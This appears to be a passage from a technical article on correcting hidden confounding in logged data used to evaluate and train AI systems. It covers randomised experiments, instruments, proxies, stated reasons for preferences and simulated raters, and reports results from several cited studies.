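An analyst whose bounds are too wide can argue for a smaller Γ or collect different data, which may take fewer cases than expected. In the example with success rates of 80% and 60%, a Γ of 2 leaves action 1's advantage anywhere between 0 and 40 percentage points, even with unlimited records. Without assuming any value of Γ, a trial that randomly assigned each action to about 50 cases would give a 95% confidence interval no wider than that range, and with 200 cases per action the interval would be half as wide (own arithmetic).

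Random assignment isn't always possible, and the alternatives replace Γ with other assumptions.

| Extra data | What they make possible | What the data can't confirm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A fair comparison of actions or answers | That future cases will resemble the trial | Some people get the worse option |
| An instrument | Narrower bounds, sometimes a single estimate | That it affects outcomes only through the action | Finding or creating one |
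| Two proxies | A correction for unrecorded context | That they reflect all of the hidden context | Extra measurements |
| Stated reasons | Fewer wrong guesses about what raters valued | That the reasons are the real ones | Raters' time |
| The context itself | Comparison of like with like, perhaps a better policy | That nothing else is missing | Privacy and equipment |
| Simulated raters | Quick ideas about which context matters | That they react as people would | Computing time |

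### A small experiment beside a large log

When users choose which chatbot to use, their ratings are confounded by their preferences. Suppose half of all readers rate short summaries 0.9, the other half rate them 0.3, and everyone rates long summaries 0.7 (my own example). Long summaries are better on average, at 0.7 against 0.6. But if 80% of the people who choose the chatbot that writes short summaries are from the half that loves them, its average rating in the log is 0.78, which makes short summaries look better than long ones.

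Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine such a log with a small experiment, in which a computer picks the model at random, and with replay, which means running each model again on stored prompts. Let r*(x, m) be the average rating of output m to prompt x in the experiment. They prove that the value of model a on prompt x is

q(x, a) = average of r*(x, m) over the outputs m that model a produces for x.

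The log doesn't appear in the formula. However confounded it is, the formula holds, and the log serves only to reduce the error in estimating r* from a few ratings. The theorem assumes the following:

- The computer's choice of model in the experiment is unrelated to the user.
- Replay produces what the model would have produced in real use, and the experiment covers similar outputs.
- A given user would rate a given output the same way in the log, in the experiment and after launch.
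- Once we know the prompt and the model, the user's hidden context has no influence on the output.
- The experiment's prompts come from the same population as future prompts.

The model must also affect the rating only through its output, which may be false if users can see a brand name (own argument).

The theorem applies only to a single prompt and answer because of its assumption about hidden context and outputs. In a longer conversation, the user's second message depends on what they thought of the first answer, so their private knowledge affects that message and everything after it. Replay can regenerate the model's first answer but not the user's reply. A developer can still assign whole conversations at random and compare the ratings at the end.

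Replay is less essential than it seems from the theorem. Random assignment alone gives an unbiased average rating for every model in the experiment (own argument). Replay makes more use of each rating, because a rating of one model's answer also helps to score similar answers from other models, possibly including new ones.

#### Six ways to use the log

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six estimators on summaries that 20 systems wrote of 48 news articles. A language model had judged the summaries, and four imagined types of reader weighted qualities such as coverage and conciseness differently. The researchers created confounding by letting a reader's type influence which system that reader used. Each estimator then recommended a system for each new article, and its regret was how far the recommended system's summary scored below the best one available.

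| Estimator | Average rank in 48 settings | Regret above the best method's |
|---|---|---|
| Log and experiment pooled, with weights tested on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Log only | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Scores from the log, corrected by the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Scores from the log, with a pooled correction | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Features from the log, scores from the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

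The method that used only the confounded log came second, so the confounding can't have done much harm to these recommendations. Many of the differences between methods are also within the noise. With 20 randomised ratings, the experiment-only method had a regret of 0.0170 in the settings with a small log and 0.0140 in those with a large one, even though it never uses the log. That difference is about as large as the gap between this method and the best one that used the log.

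With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment-only method matched or slightly beat the best log-based method. It also had the lowest regret of the four methods reported when the score rewarded only nearly perfect summaries, at 0.038 against 0.042 for pooling and 0.048 for the log alone.

The ranking changed when the task was to estimate each system's average score. With 200 randomised ratings and 20,000 log entries, the typical error was 0.081 using the experiment alone and 0.048 using the log alone. The method that came last at recommending, which learns useful features from the log and fits the scores to the experiment, had a typical error of only 0.019.

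That method's weakness is clearer in the coding test, which used proposed fixes for real software bugs. The features described qualities such as a fix's size and focus. When the score depended only on such qualities, the method's regret was 0.004 lower than that of the better of two log-based methods. When the score gave full weight to whether the fix worked, its regret was 0.042 higher. The method started to do worse than the log-based one when the weight on a working fix reached about a quarter of its maximum. Before relying on features from a log, a developer should check that they predict the outcome that matters.

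In both tests, the researchers drew the "log" and the "experiment" from the same stored outputs. Jin and Syrgkanis say a live randomised trial should confirm any deployment decision.

### Instruments

When nobody can set the action directly, it may still be possible to influence it. An influence can serve as an instrument if it is unrelated to the hidden context and affects the outcome only through the action. Hruza and colleagues mention random assignment in a trial where some patients don't comply, and gene variants, which people inherit by chance.

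Suppose hospital software suggests action 1 or action 0 at random, and doctors are free to ignore it (own example). When it suggests action 1, they take action 1 in 90% of cases, and 80% of those succeed. Action 1 could have succeeded in anywhere from none to all of the other 10%, so its success rate across all cases is between 72% and 82%. When the software suggests action 0, doctors take it in 80% of cases, and 60% of those succeed, so action 0's rate is between 48% and 68%. Action 1 is therefore better by at least 4 points, whatever the doctors knew. With the ordinary log and no limit on Γ, the difference could be anywhere from −40 to +60 points.

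The ranges are this narrow because the doctors mostly followed the suggestions. If they had followed the suggestion of action 1 only 60% of the time, with the same success rate, its range would be 48% to 88%. Hruza and colleagues prove that the gap between a policy's worst-case loss and its true loss is at most the average combined width of the bounds on all the actions, so a stronger instrument reduces unnecessary caution by narrowing those bounds.

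Randomising the suggestion makes it unrelated to hidden context, but doesn't ensure that it affects the outcome only through the action. A doctor who sees an unexpected suggestion may also watch the patient more closely, and we can't rule this out from the log.

A single estimate for everyone requires further assumptions. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* assumes completeness, which means that the instruments vary in enough ways to distinguish any two explanations of the data. For example, a suggestion with two possible values yields only two average outcomes, which aren't enough to determine the separate effects of three drugs (own example).

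Instruments have a narrower use for demonstrations without outcomes. Shao and colleagues, for example, use old history as the instrument. They acknowledge that nobody can generally verify how old the history must be, although independence tests can reveal some bad choices. In their airline simulation, when the noise lasted 20 steps, their method did little better than one that made no attempt to infer what the expert knew. They also say that the method doesn't suit healthcare, where hidden influences seldom simply add to the intended action.

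### Proxies

A proxy is a recorded variable that imperfectly reflects the hidden context. The doctors in the earlier example give a harsh, useless drug mostly to patients who look strong (own example, with invented numbers). Half of the patients are strong, and 90% of them survive, compared with 50% of the frail. The doctors give the drug to 80% of the strong and 20% of the frail. In the log, 82% of treated patients and 58% of untreated patients survive, but overall survival would be 70% whether the doctors treated everyone or no one.

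Now suppose a nurse tests every patient's grip, and 80% of the strong patients and 30% of the frail ones pass. Comparing patients with the same test result reduces the drug's apparent benefit only from 24 points to 20, because many frail patients pass and some strong ones fail.

A second proxy allows a proper correction. Suppose the chart also shows whether each patient arrived on foot, which is true of 90% of the strong and 40% of the frail. Among treated patients, the two groups look like this:

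| Treated patients | Passed the grip test | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived on foot | 75% | 86% |
| Did not arrive on foot | 50% | 66% |

Each extra point in the pass rate goes with 0.8 extra points of survival. Among all patients, treated or not, 55% pass. If everyone got the drug, 66 + 0.8 × 5 = 70% would therefore survive, which is correct. The same calculation for untreated patients also gives 70%.

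In general, the analyst looks for a function h of one proxy W that satisfies

E[Y − h(W, a) | Z, A = a] = 0

for every value of the other proxy Z. The average of h(W, a) over all cases is then the average outcome if everyone got action a. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* uses equations of this type, with the recorded context as a further input.

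This works only if the doctors didn't use the grip test in deciding and treatment doesn't affect its result. The way a patient arrives must have no effect of its own on survival. The proxies must also reflect every hidden factor that matters. If doctors also considered the family's wishes, and neither proxy is related to those, the correction can be wrong without any sign in the data. This requirement, a form of completeness, can't be tested because it concerns a variable nobody recorded.

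The proxies are needed only in the data used for learning, so a hospital could collect them in a one-off study and deploy a policy that doesn't use them. The data can also come from more than one source. One hospital's records may show how outcomes depend on treatment and a side measurement, while another's show how common each value of that measurement is among the patients the policy will serve. Each source has to match the target population only in the part it supplies, but each match needs its own justification.

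### Asking people for their reasons

A rating records which option a person preferred but not why. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who wants a robot to fetch a box big enough for some toys. If the big box is red in every comparison, a reward model may learn to give red boxes higher scores.

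Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a sentence such as "the cube is larger" to each comparison. A language model turns the sentence into a vector ψ, and the reward model represents each recorded robot movement as a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ,

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ,

and a remainder. Training makes the part along the stated reason account for the preference. In the strict version, it also penalises any difference between the two options in the score from the remainder. A looser version only requires that difference to be smaller than the one along the reason.

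The main test trained reward models on simulated tasks in which the larger cube always had the same colour, then swapped the colours. The table shows accuracy after the swap in the two-task version of the test, averaged over three runs. With the original colours, every method in the table predicted at least 94% of preferences on these two tasks.

| Training data and method | Pick up the larger cube | Place the larger cube |
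|---|---|---|
| Preferences only, separate model for each task | 54% | 83% |
| Preferences only, shared model | 60% | 82% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 94% |

Collecting reasons isn't enough, since simply adding them as a training target hardly helped. The strict version still reached 78% on the picking task when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, and 91% with twice as many comparisons. But with four training tasks, it scored 86% on pulling the cube, lower than the 91% scored by the shared model without reasons.

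People seldom list everything that influenced them. In another of Hwang and colleagues' tests, several factors determined each preference, but the simulated rater named only one, usually an important one. The misleading cue was the background colour. After the colours were swapped, separate models trained on preferences alone were right 23% and 11% of the time on two tasks. The strict version of ReCouPLe was right 71% and 76% of the time, and the looser one 79% and 90%. Incomplete reasons can still help a lot, and the looser version did better with them in this test.

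All of these reasons were true because a program generated them, but people sometimes make up reasons afterwards without realising it. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained a choice they hadn't made. An invented reason could be worse than no reason, because ReCouPLe would train the model to rely on the wrong feature and discount the right one (own argument). A developer can check a reason by changing only the feature the rater named and seeing whether other raters' verdicts change.

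Hwang and colleagues' problem also differs from hidden context in that the size of the cube was in the data, and the model only had to learn that it mattered. If a rater writes that a cited page doesn't support the answer, no feature of the answer's text corresponds to that reason. But a developer can use the rater's explanation to identify which verdicts depended on outside information, then give the model the page or leave those comparisons out.

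### Recording the context and giving it to the model

The most direct solution is to record what the person knew. In the version of the hidden-coin game where the expert follows the coin only 60% of the time, logging the coin would correct the misleading success rates, because an analyst could see that action 1 always wins on one side and always loses on the other. A policy that also sees the coin when it acts can win every time, outperforming the expert (own arithmetic).

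Recording the context for the analyst is enough to correct an evaluation, but a better policy usually requires the context at deployment too. Neither helps much with evaluation if the expert always chose actions based only on the context, because the log then contains no cases of action 1 in contexts where it loses. Only an experiment would show what happens in those cases.

For ratings, the missing data can be easy to collect. The rating software can save the pages a rater opens and pass their text to the reward model. For driving demonstrations, a microphone in the car can record what the driver hears. But *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* notes that recording every relevant variable may be expensive or impossible, and some impressions, such as a doctor's sense that a patient looks unwell, are hard to put into a database.

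Privacy rules out some recordings. Few people would accept constant audio recording inside their car, or a chatbot that stores their medical history to interpret one rating. It may be enough to store less, such as a note that a horn sounded instead of the audio, or a rater's profession instead of their name. Researchers could also record the full context for a small group who agree to it, and use that sample to estimate how misleading the rest of the data could be. But people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

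A simulation in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that even a rough record can be useful. The simulated person acted on a biased estimate of a hidden number, and the learner received a noisy but unbiased reading of the same number. A policy that used the reading did better than one that ignored it, and the gap grew as the confounding became stronger. But the reading gave direct information about the best action, so the test shows the value of extra information more than the removal of bias. In the drug example, a rough record on its own removed only about a sixth of the bias.

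### Simulated raters

A developer could use a language model to play the raters instead of recruiting people, then show the same simulated user two chatbots, or one answer with and without some context, at little cost. This seems to give a clean comparison, because both versions start from an identical description.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, explain why showing different versions to a simulated person may not be equivalent to a real experiment. A description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person's traits unspecified, and the language model fills them in based on the text that follows. If one health coach talks in technical terms, the model may simulate a serious athlete, while a coach who speaks more generally may get a less active man. Lin and colleagues call this user drift. In their notation, L is the description, X the full set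 of personal traits and A the version shown. The simulated response averages over P(X | A, L), whereas a real experiment averages over P(X | L), because the traits real people already have don't depend on which coach they meet.

Suppose that athletes rate any coach 4 out of 5 and inactive people rate any coach 3 (own example). If the technical coach turns 80% of the simulated users into athletes and the other coach turns only 30%, their average ratings are 3.8 and 3.3, even though the coaches are equally good. Simulating more users would only make this false difference look more certain.

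Lin and colleagues tested for drift by asking the simulated users about things that the experiment shouldn't change, such as their race, citizenship or political party. They tested six models in a survey about immigration, which opened with one of two leading statements, and in conversations with an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film. Most models' answers differed between the two conditions, though two older and smaller models showed very little drift in the film test.

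Some apparent drift is due to chance. With 30 trials per condition, as in most of the tests, answers to an evenly split yes-or-no question would differ by about 10 percentage points on average even without any drift. With the 5 trials used for one model, they would differ by about 25 points (own arithmetic). Some control questions are also imperfect, because a leading statement about immigration could affect how real people answer questions about other political priorities.

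The proposed remedy is to specify more about each simulated user in advance. After each round, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users for further traits, picked one set of answers for each user, and added it to that user's description in both conditions. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes increased the drift. Adding answers to questions closely related to the topic usually reduced it, especially in the survey, but some models hardly improved in the conversations. The estimated effects changed during the early rounds and then settled. Lin and colleagues caution that this doesn't show all the bias is gone, and they didn't compare the results with those of the same experiments on real people.

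Simulated raters are a poor way to set Λ, because adding context to see how much a verdict changes may also change which rater the model simulates. They are more useful for suggesting which kinds of context might matter, so that a developer can spend a limited budget for human raters on those.
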